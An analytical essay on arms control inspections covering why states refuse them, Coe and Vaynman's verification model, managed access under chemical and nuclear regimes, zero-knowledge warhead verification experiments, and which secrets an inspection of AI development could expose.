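The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is violating an agreement. Violators refuse inspection 90% of the time, and compliant states, which fear spies, refuse 60% of the time. Of 100 such states, 18 of the 20 violators and 48 of the 80 compliant states would refuse. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a state is a violator from 20% to 18 in 66, or about 27%.

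Suppose that safer inspections reduce refusals by compliant states to 5%, while violators still refuse 90% of the time. Then 4 compliant states and 18 violators refuse, so about 82% of refusals come from violators. A refusal makes a violation more likely than not once fewer than 22.5% of compliant states refuse. Changing the violators' behaviour would matter much less. If every violator refused but 60% of compliant states still did too, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation only to 29%.

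An inspectorate could also make inspections safe from espionage by letting its inspectors see almost nothing. Violators would then accept, because they would avoid the penalty for refusing at little risk of being caught. If only 10% of violators and 5% of compliant states refused, a refusal would raise the probability that a state is in violation from 20% to 33%. An acceptance would lower it only to 19%.

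| Invented inspection | Violators that refuse | Compliant states that refuse | Chance of violation after a refusal | Chance of violation after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but leaky | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Thorough and safe | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Weak and safe | 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% |

Iraq exploited weak inspections in this way in 1991, when it admitted inspectors to sites it had already emptied.

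The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the initial chance of a violation is 5% instead of 20%, a refusal of the thorough and safe inspection raises it to only 49%. Two governments that trust a state to different degrees can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same refusal.

When several refusals share a cause, the later ones add little new evidence. In the leaky case, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of five refusals would give a 65% chance of a violation. That figure would be too high if all five had the same innocent cause, such as a ruler's fear of assassination. The site also matters, because a compliant state is more likely to refuse access to its leader's home than to a fertiliser warehouse. A refusal at the warehouse is therefore more suspicious.

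People do not always draw the inference that the theory recommends. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by the economists Jin, Luca and Martin in which players disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. The other players trusted silent players too much. CIA analysts made the opposite mistake about Iraq after 1995, giving too little weight to innocent reasons for secrecy. The experiments involved strangers playing a simple game, so they are a poor guide to how governments treat an old enemy.

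### Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control

Fear of leakage can also prevent states from agreeing to inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled a dispute between a state that might arm and a state that might monitor it. The two states bargain over many rounds. In each round, the monitoring state either makes an offer or ends the bargaining with a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. A state that accepts can still invest secretly in a new weapon.

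The investment costs k and succeeds in that round with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the arming state is open. But openness also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, because its inspectors may have recruited informants, helped coup plotters or identified targets.

An agreement has to remove the arming state's temptation to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman show that it can do so only if

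δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ, which is below 1, is the weight the states give to the next round relative to the present one. S is the two states' total gain from keeping the agreement rather than letting it collapse, and so the largest reward the monitoring state could offer for compliance. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapon than under punishment. The left side is the most the arming state could expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum is higher when a state can arm quickly or when a small violation would matter a great deal, so a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban.

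The agreement also has to be safe for the state that opens itself. In slightly simplified notation, the second condition is

1 + δW(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is the monitoring state's expected payoff from a conflict after it has learned what monitoring at level τ reveals. R is the arming state's expected payoff if it shuts the inspectors out and then arms. The 1 is the value of what the states are dividing in the current round, and the right side is its value over all rounds. If the left side is larger, no division can make both states prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it. W rises with τ when inspectors learn militarily useful information, so this condition sets a maximum for τ, the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum for τ is no higher than this maximum.

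In this model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always find an acceptable agreement, even if one of them could arm quickly and was strongly tempted to cheat. They would not need perfect monitoring. Distrust alone does not prevent arms control, because enough inspection can always overcome it. Agreements fail when inspectors cannot learn enough about compliance without also learning too much else of military use.

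The model is less useful for interpreting a particular refusal. Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know how much an inspection would harm the host, so the monitoring state never mistakes fear of spying for guilt. They also leave out states that would not arm even without an agreement. In a real refusal, an outsider usually doesn't know what the host fears or whether it wants the weapon, so the Bayesian calculation is still needed.

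### The historical evidence for the model

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq, the interwar period and the Cold War. For Iraq they rely on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved Saddam's palaces, his security service or similar places. They conclude that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that the 2003 war would not have happened.

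This conclusion goes too far. Until 1995 Iraq was concealing parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme, and in 1998 it was still withholding records that might have helped Iran claim compensation. The conclusion also holds only if the United States would have settled for disarmament, but Madeleine Albright had said sanctions would stay until Saddam left. Iraq also fits the model awkwardly, because the model assumes both states know how dangerous inspections seem to the inspected state, while Coe and Vaynman write that American officials were largely unaware of how dangerous they seemed to Saddam.

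The interwar evidence is stronger, because the same governments accepted limits on some weapons and rejected them on others. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 restricted large warships without any inspections, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because factories could switch from civilian to military aeroplanes and conscription gave a country trained reserves. Inspections could have helped, and British and French officials thought that Allied inspectors had successfully monitored German disarmament after the First World War.

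Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France saw it, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Like Khrushchev thirty years later, they were hiding weakness rather than a secret arsenal. British officials gave their reasons in confidential papers for their own government, where they had little need of a respectable excuse. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

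A 1951 CIA report described the problem in much the same way: more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide things but expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count missiles without entering the other's territory.

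They attribute the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to changes in the inspections and in how dangerous each side thought they were. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military had been resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. For years, then, the Soviet Union had refused inspections partly to protect its armed forces rather than the country. This is a problem for any model that treats a state as a single decision-maker. It also makes the theory harder to test, because new leaders can see inspections as more or less dangerous even if the secrets stay the same.

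Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of that spending better-protected inspections could have prevented.

They also defend a gap in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a future war, whereas monitoring civilian plants carried little risk of revealing other military secrets. The second judgement has looked less reassuring since 2025, when the United States and Israel bombed the enrichment plants themselves.

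### Better sensors and technologies that resist inspection

A new sensor does not necessarily make an agreement easier, because it may collect more intelligence as well as catch more cheating, raising both τ and W. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) evaluates any new technology on three criteria: how much it lets a state observe without the other's cooperation, whether it allows demonstrable control over the information collected, and whether it makes hiding easier. She applies them to small satellites, drones, AI and digital manufacturing (such as 3D printing). UNSCOM's camera relays, which reportedly hid American antennas, show why control has to be demonstrable.

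How much an inspection exposes depends on the technology being limited as well as on the sensor. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian versions look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. They applied this classification to 24 technologies, splitting some into periods as they changed, for a total of 29 episodes.

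| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Verification posed few problems. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States often relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology. Some agreements used intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology after 1970. Almost no agreements. |

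Space technology is a useful test because space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, since American officials were confident they could recognise such a weapon. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans said they would not use it as a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Verification was difficult, but that difficulty also gave the administration a convenient objection because it wanted to develop its own space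 weapons.

Nuclear technology was just as hard to classify from outside, but it was isolated from most other military and industrial activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also thought inspections could give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb. Coe and Vaynman leave out this sort of benefit, arguing that a state would reveal any helpful information even without an agreement. But a rival may not believe a state's own account until an inspector has confirmed it.

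The classification has other weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe judged for themselves which technologies were in wide use or hard to recognise, and only five episodes fell into the worst category. They acknowledge that a favourable technology doesn't guarantee an agreement. Long-range missiles are in their best category, yet the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

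Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and governments will be reluctant to disclose algorithms they also use elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict how they use AI rather than what they build, although other states could then respond to a violation only after it had caused damage.

This forecast is plausible for an agreement that requires inspectors to read code. It is less well supported for limits on computing, which Vaynman and Volpe did not test. They left microprocessors and other components out of their data, and AI is not one of their 24 technologies. Large clusters of chips are also easier to find and count than algorithms, which is why Daley places them between missiles and biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe held monitoring methods constant to isolate the effect of the technology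 being limited. Their pessimism about AI therefore depends on inspectors having no way to check a developer's computing without seeing its algorithms.

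## How nuclear and chemical inspections limit what inspectors learn

Inspectorates have used three methods to keep inspectors from learning too much. They have changed who employs the inspectors and who sees their data, let hosts cover sensitive items during a visit, and developed instruments that show only a pass or a fail. Treaties and Security Council resolutions already contain the staffing rules and the right to cover items. The pass-or-fail instruments could protect secrets best, but so far they have worked only in laboratories and exercises, partly because each side has to trust a machine that the other could have rigged.

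### Who employs the inspectors and who sees their data

In January 1999 the Security Council asked a panel led by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, how inspectors could return to Iraq. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association, and they wanted inspections to become, if anything, more intrusive. The UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999) recommends that inspectors be UN employees. It also says the UN should buy monitoring technology independently and rely less on "cost-free" experts, whose own governments still paid them. Under its proposals, governments would give intelligence to inspectors but receive none from them, though the two could talk to clarify a tip. The report also suggests a supervisory commission that could hear Iraq's complaints about inspections.

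Most of what the panel wrote about confidentiality concerned the inspectors' plans and the governments that gave them tips. It offered little protection for Iraq's legitimate secrets beyond a sentence saying that monitoring should serve only the purposes in the Council's resolutions.

In resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC, the UN Security Council adopted the staffing advice and made the new inspectors international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) extended UN contracts even to specialists who joined a single inspection. A government could lend an expert free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.

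In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, Hans Blix explained UNMOVIC's rule of taking intelligence from governments but giving none back. A government that supplied a tip would decide whether inspectors could act on it, and Blix said he would throw out anyone he caught working for another agency. He acknowledged one exception, which was that UNMOVIC might have to tell intelligence agencies what it was interested in. An agency asked about a particular factory learns that inspectors suspect the site.

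In Iraq, UNMOVIC made its inspectors UN employees so that they would not also work for a government, and it used the one-way rule to stop governments from putting lawful findings to other uses. Neither measure gave complete protection. Article 100 depends on the honesty of the staff, and the worst penalty Blix mentioned was dismissal. UNMOVIC also reported to the Security Council, whose members included the governments that Iraq feared. Blix pointed out that IAEA agreements promise to keep a state's information confidential, whereas UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq. Staffing rules could not prevent eavesdropping either. In February 2004 Australia's public broadcaster reported that Western intelligence agencies had tapped Blix's mobile phone when he was in Iraq.

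A strict one-way rule also makes it harder to investigate equipment and enforce export controls. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that inspectors in the 1990s routinely asked supplier countries about equipment they found in Iraq, and that governments could use inspectors' findings to prosecute companies that broke export controls.

Despite these reforms, Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, as Blix told the Security Council in a report that 1earthmedia reposted. Iraqi officials still called him a spy, according to The Nation's *Blix Not Bombs*. But Iraq also objected to the terms of resolution 1284, which offered to suspend sanctions rather than lift them, so its refusal is a poor test of the staffing rules. Blix thought Saddam had a valid fear of inspectors passing their findings on conventional weapons to foreign agencies, which could use them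 to choose targets, according to *Seeking the Truth* by the journalist Bonnie Azab Powell (2004).

### The right to reject an inspector

States that accept IAEA inspections can also reject individual inspectors. The agency proposes names, and if a state objects to someone, either then or later, the agency has to propose someone else. If repeated objections impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. Iran used this right in 2023 to exclude several inspectors. Iraq had no such right in the 1990s, so it broke the Security Council's rules when it expelled the American inspectors.

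The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure. Every member receives each proposed inspector's name, nationality, rank and qualifications, according to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A member can reject anyone on the list in writing, but once told of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that inspection's team. This timing is sensible because a host with something to hide could otherwise gain a few days by objecting to the team at the airport.

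The right to reject inspectors protects a host only against spies it has already identified. It also lets a violator remove the inspectors most likely to catch it. The inspectors Iran excluded were among the IAEA's most experienced.

### How managed access works during a visit

Managed access lets a host cover, remove or restrict access to sensitive items during an inspection, as long as the host still helps inspectors determine whether it is complying. The most detailed rules cover challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and are published by the OPCW, which carries out the inspections. Suppose one member accuses another of making nerve agent at a factory that develops secret rocket fuel. The inspection would go as follows.

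1. The accuser names the site and sends a diagram of it. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
2. The host can propose a wider boundary than the accuser asked for, and the two sides can argue about it for up to three days after the team reaches the site. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, the host has to start recording every vehicle that leaves. Inspectors take over at the gates when they arrive and can search departing trucks, but not people or their private cars.
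3. The host has to let the team inside within 108 hours of its landing. It first gives a briefing, at which it can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons.
4. Before inspectors enter a building, staff can take papers out of the offices, put covers over equipment, log off computers and switch off displays.
5. If inspectors take a sample, the host can limit the analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present. The inspectors would learn that the sample contained no nerve agent but not what was in the rocket fuel.
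6. If the host does not want inspectors in every building, it can let them choose a certain number at random. The same method works for rooms inside a building. In exceptional cases, the host can admit only one member of the team.
7. For anything it has covered or closed off, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it has no banned purpose. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

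Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods, avoid recording facts clearly unrelated to the accusation, and discard irrelevant material they collect by accident.

Random choice is useful because the host doesn't know which buildings to clear. If a site has 20 buildings and inspectors choose 5 at random, the host keeps 15 closed, and the inspectors have a 25% chance of entering the only one with a violation. If 4 of the buildings contain evidence, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to 72%. Random choice is therefore much better for catching a large programme than for finding one hidden laboratory.

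The duty in step 7 separates managed access from a partial refusal. A host that covers a machine and offers no other evidence about it is breaking the rules, even if the machine isn't used for anything banned. But the host and the inspectors can disagree about what "reasonable" means, and 108 hours is long enough to move small items or wipe a computer. Someone could also carry documents out, since the inspectors may not search people.

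Managed access protects against both inspectors who also work for someone else and later misuse of lawfully collected data, because inspectors cannot report what they did not see. The convention also excludes the accuser's nationals from the team, but it allows the accuser to send an observer. The host decides how much of the site the observer may enter, but the team keeps the observer informed of its findings, so the accuser still learns something. If an inspector leaks a secret, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and can waive the inspector's legal immunity in serious cases. The OPCW itself is not liable, so a company that loses a valuable formula cannot claim its losses from the organisation.

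No member has requested a challenge inspection, so these rules remain untested in a real dispute. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator.

### Managed access at nuclear sites

Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol contains a shorter version of these rules. The protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997 and most of its members have since accepted, gives the agency stronger inspection powers. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for building nuclear weapons. It can tell the agency in advance where it may want managed access. The arrangements must still let the agency do what it needs to establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

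That list does not include ordinary military secrets. The United States therefore excluded activities of direct national security significance from its own version of the protocol. It could do so because, as a recognised nuclear power, it accepts such inspections voluntarily. If a state without nuclear weapons had the same exemption, the agency could not check the places where a secret weapons programme is most likely to be.

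Unlike the chemical rules, managed access has been used at nuclear sites. Brazil's covered centrifuges were an early example. A more contentious case was Parchin, an Iranian military base where the agency suspected past work on nuclear explosives. In September 2015, Iranian technicians, rather than inspectors, took swabs inside a building there while the agency monitored them. Critics thought it absurd to let a suspect collect the evidence. Even so, the agency reported that December that its sampling results and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building's purpose. The case suggests that inspectors can give up much of their direct access and still contradict the state they are inspecting. However, Iran had spent years renovating the site before the samples were taken, and the agency could not establish everything that had happened there.

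### What trial inspections found about trade secrets

While negotiating the chemical convention, governments carried out more than forty trial inspections at their own military and civilian plants. In June 1992, Spain gave the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place, a report on a trial challenge inspection.

Americans drew different lessons from this experience. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found an unavoidable trade-off between gathering enough information to verify compliance and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that companies could reduce the danger by preparing in advance. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that the government's own trial inspections showed that companies risked losing confidential information.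 The same fear of industrial espionage came up that April at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Both views could be right. A company that knows inspectors are coming can decide what to cover and rehearse the visit, but one that has never heard of the treaty could reveal a lot in a surprise inspection. The National Center complained that most of the companies likely to be affected did not know about the treaty.

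Early results from real inspections favoured the treaty's supporters. GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), testimony by Congress's audit office, reported that the first seven American companies to be inspected had generally been able to protect their proprietary information. Seven companies are a small sample, and a company may not notice that an inspector has memorised something. The inspections were also routine, with no accusation to investigate.

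The host has less control over samples taken outside a plant than over what inspectors see inside it. In a challenge inspection, the team can take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site, starting as soon as it arrives. A modern laboratory can identify traces of many substances in these samples, including ingredients that a company or an army wants to keep secret. There is little public evidence on how much a real sample would reveal. Analysing samples on site with software that can report only banned chemicals is less drastic than the American ban on sending them abroad, but the host then has to trust the analyser.

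### Information barriers

Covers and closed doors don't help when inspectors need to check the secret object itself, as they do with nuclear warheads. An inspector who could measure a warhead freely might learn how to build or defeat one, but an inspector who saw only a sealed container could not tell whether it held a weapon or scrap metal. American and Russian treaties limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but never required either country to show that it had dismantled a warhead.

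An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. A radiation detector examines a container, a computer analyses the readings, and a green or red light comes on. The computer either checks for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed attribute tests through the Trilateral Initiative. The tests checked that plutonium was present, exceeded a minimum mass and had a mix of isotopes within agreed limits. The project produced prototypes but ended before the agency had used them to verify any weapons material. One advantage of attribute tests is that they don't require a genuine warhead for comparison. However, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge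 Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which deceptions will pass.

In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway tested an information barrier they had designed together, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and British officials playing the inspectors. The exercise showed that a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons could jointly develop such a device. It could not show how either would behave if the inspection involved a real warhead and an enemy state.

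In principle, an information barrier protects against most forms of leakage. An inspector who works for a spy agency has only a green light to report, governments have no detailed findings to misuse, and a hacker who breaks into the inspectorate finds nothing worth stealing. But the secret readings still exist briefly inside the machine. The barrier therefore makes equipment with a hidden function much more dangerous, because an inspectorate that rigged it could collect what the host wanted to protect.

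### A warhead test that never records the secret

Princeton nuclear arms control researcher Glaser, computer scientist Barak and physicist Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without recording the secret. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They published the full proposal in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

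They explained the principle with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She secretly prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets match in every pair, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags held the same number, but he cannot tell how many marbles came from a bag and how many were already in the bucket.

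For a warhead, neutrons replace the marbles. A machine fires neutrons through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. Together, the counts would form a highly secret image, like an X-ray. So before the inspection, the host privately loads the detectors with a "negative" of that image. The two sides agree in advance on the total every detector should show if the object is genuine.

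In an example with invented numbers, the agreed total for one detector is 100, the count it would show if nothing blocked the neutrons. A genuine warhead lets 30 neutrons through, so the host preloads 70. The inspector sees 100 for both the reference warhead and the inspected one. She already knew that an honest test would show 100, so the result doesn't reveal that the warhead lets 30 neutrons through.

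A dishonest host might present a fake that lets 45 neutrons through and preload the detector behind it with 55, so that the total is still 100. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which preloaded detector goes behind which object.

| | Reading for the reference warhead | Reading for the inspected object |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 70 + 30 = 100 | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| Fake, with each detector behind the object it was made for | 70 + 30 = 100 | 55 + 45 = 100 |
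| Fake, with the detectors swapped | 55 + 30 = 85 | 70 + 45 = 115 |

A host who cheats this way escapes detection half the time. If the two sides repeat the test with fresh preloads, the chance of escaping every time falls to a quarter after two rounds and to 1 in 32, about 3%, after five. Glaser (2015) gave the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. A host who is caught also reveals information, because the readings of 85 and 115 depend on the objects. This should discourage cheating, but an honest host who prepares a preload carelessly would leak information in the same way.

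Neutron counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of their average, so a detector that should show 100 will often show 90 or 110, and a reading of 115 is only weak evidence of a fake. Using ten times as many neutrons makes a fake easier to detect, because it would give about 1,150 instead of 1,000, while the usual fluctuation would be only about 32. If the host could set the preload to exactly 70, only the 30 neutrons from the warhead would fluctuate, and an inspector who saw enough readings could work out that secret number from their spread. The host therefore has to make the preload with neutrons too, so that the total varies just as it would if no warhead were there.

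### The experiments

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the protocol with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood. Their detectors had no electronics. Each contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck them, and the researchers counted the bubbles in photographs.

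They preloaded seven detectors with the negative of one pattern of cubes, aiming for a total of 1,191 bubbles in each over ten exposures. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the counts varied around that total as chance predicts. The test clearly detected three fakes: a mirror image of the pattern, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline, since a genuine object would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for differences that small.

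Philippe and colleagues also calculated a host's odds of cheating successfully in a larger inspection, with one reference warhead and nine others. The host's best strategy is to present nine fakes with nine matching preloads. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the one genuine preload ends up with the reference warhead, and then everything passes. Otherwise, the host escapes only if the test misses the mismatch, which is assumed to happen 10% of the time. The host's total chance of escaping detection in a single round is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. The researchers thought this might be enough to deter a host, who would be risking nine fakes at once.

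The experiment demonstrated the principle well, but with very simple objects, one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. A real warhead has a more complicated shape, and a host would have more ways to disguise a fake.

Other groups have tried to identify the material more directly. Some isotopes absorb neutrons strongly at particular energies. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, a 2019 study by Engel and Danagoulian, describes a method that uses this effect. The host places a filter of secret composition in the neutron beam, and the detector measures the combined effect of the filter and the warhead. The inspector can therefore compare two warheads behind the same filter but cannot separate either warhead's effect from the filter's.

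*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every measurement in a template test depends on the template being a genuine warhead. The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The two sides would then keep joint custody of the warhead until it reached the laboratory. The test protects the warhead's design very well, but inspectors first have to visit one of the most sensitive places in the country, where ordinary managed access would have to protect everything they saw.

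### Equipment that both sides must trust

The host has to be sure that an instrument does not leak secrets, which Glaser and colleagues call certification, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to pass a fake, which they call authentication. The two checks interfere with each other. If the inspectors bring the instrument, the host will want to take it apart, and could alter it in the process. If the host supplies it or stores it between visits, the inspectors will want to examine it afterwards. But an instrument that has measured a warhead may contain traces of the measurement, so the host will not want it to leave.

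Modern electronics make this much worse. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that a chip can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Neither side can therefore fully rule out an extra circuit. Other researchers have suggested using 1980s computers, which have larger parts, but someone still has to check their software.

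The zero-knowledge protocol reduces the problem, because the inspector can look at all the final readings, but does not remove it. In the design by Philippe and colleagues, the inspector may count the bubbles but must not measure how radioactive the detectors have become, so she cannot simply take a used detector home. The host also has to keep the preloads hidden until the test is over.

Researchers have proposed several ways for both sides to check the equipment.

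- **Develop it together.** Goldston argued in APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 article in a physicists' newsletter, that if each side knows what a simple device should look like, it can check that the one that arrives is the same. Joint design makes it easier to recognise a change, but it doesn't prevent one.
- **Destroy some copies.** The inspectors supply several identical instruments, and the host chooses most of them at random and takes them apart. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the host destroys all but two of *n* copies. They put the chance of missing a malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. That is the chance that two particular copies both survive. If a single rigged copy were enough to steal the secret, it would survive 20% of the time, so the host would need many more copies to feel safe.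 The method also assumes that the host would recognise a hidden function when it saw one.
- **Make the detector impossible to copy.** In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes bubble detectors that scatter laser light in a complicated, unique way. She keeps a private list of how each one responds to a laser from different positions, so she can later tell if the host has swapped it. The host can X-ray the detectors without affecting them and destroy a random selection.
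- **Use parts large enough to see.** Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical components, each roughly a centimetre in size, with no software or programmable chips. Both sides could X-ray or cut open any part. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal from the detector.

The circuit built by Kowitt and colleagues is the most direct attempt at an instrument that both sides could inspect completely. It counts only neutrons that arrive within agreed intervals, measured in millionths of a second, and shows the total on a row of lights. One interval corresponds to an energy at which uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons, and the other to energies at which neither of the isotopes tested does. The inspector sees only the two counts. In the test, a uranium foil in the beam represented the secret filter. The ratio between the counts was 0.372 for highly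 enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which represented a fake. The difference is far too large to be chance.

Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out a procedure for certifying the circuit or addressed possible tampering with the detector, cables, power supply or neutron generator. They did not test objects with the right material in the wrong shape, and they had no plutonium. The generator's output varied by more than 15% within a single day, and the main result uses only the two days on which it was stable. These are ordinary problems for a prototype, but a government would want all of them solved before putting its warheads in front of the machine.

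There has been little pressure to solve these problems. Goldston described his field's situation in 2015 as "Wait and Hurry Up". The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of more than 25 countries, has worked on tools and procedures for over a decade, but *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that it has tested them only in notional exercises. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. Nobody therefore knows whether a military that distrusted the inspectors would accept the mathematics or still refuse because it could not rule out a trick that its own scientists had missed.

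## What an inspection of AI development could give away

The one major secret to protect in a warhead test is the weapon's design, while an AI developer has several, some much easier for an inspector to take than others. A compliant state's reason to refuse a particular inspection therefore depends on which secrets that inspection could expose and how damaging their loss would be.

### How large the secrets are

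A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, fills two terabytes if each weight takes up two bytes. If the host let inspectors send out only one kilobyte a second, enough for short written reports, copying the model would take 63 years. A thief who rounded each weight to half a byte, making the model slightly worse, would still need almost 16 years. Three pages on how to train the model could be sent in about ten seconds. Limits on outgoing data therefore protect the weights well but do almost nothing to protect the training method, which an inspector might also remember.

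A model is easier to steal if it was adapted from a public one. Companies often adapt public models by changing a small share of the weights, and *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief then needs only that share. If that share were a thousandth of a trillion weights, it would fill two gigabytes and take 23 days to send.

The full set of training data, which includes text, images and code, can be bigger than the model, but a list of its sources and their proportions may fit on a page. Customer data consists of what people type into a model and what it answers. The whole record is enormous, but a single diplomat's conversation is a few kilobytes, and leaking it would harm someone who never agreed to an inspection.

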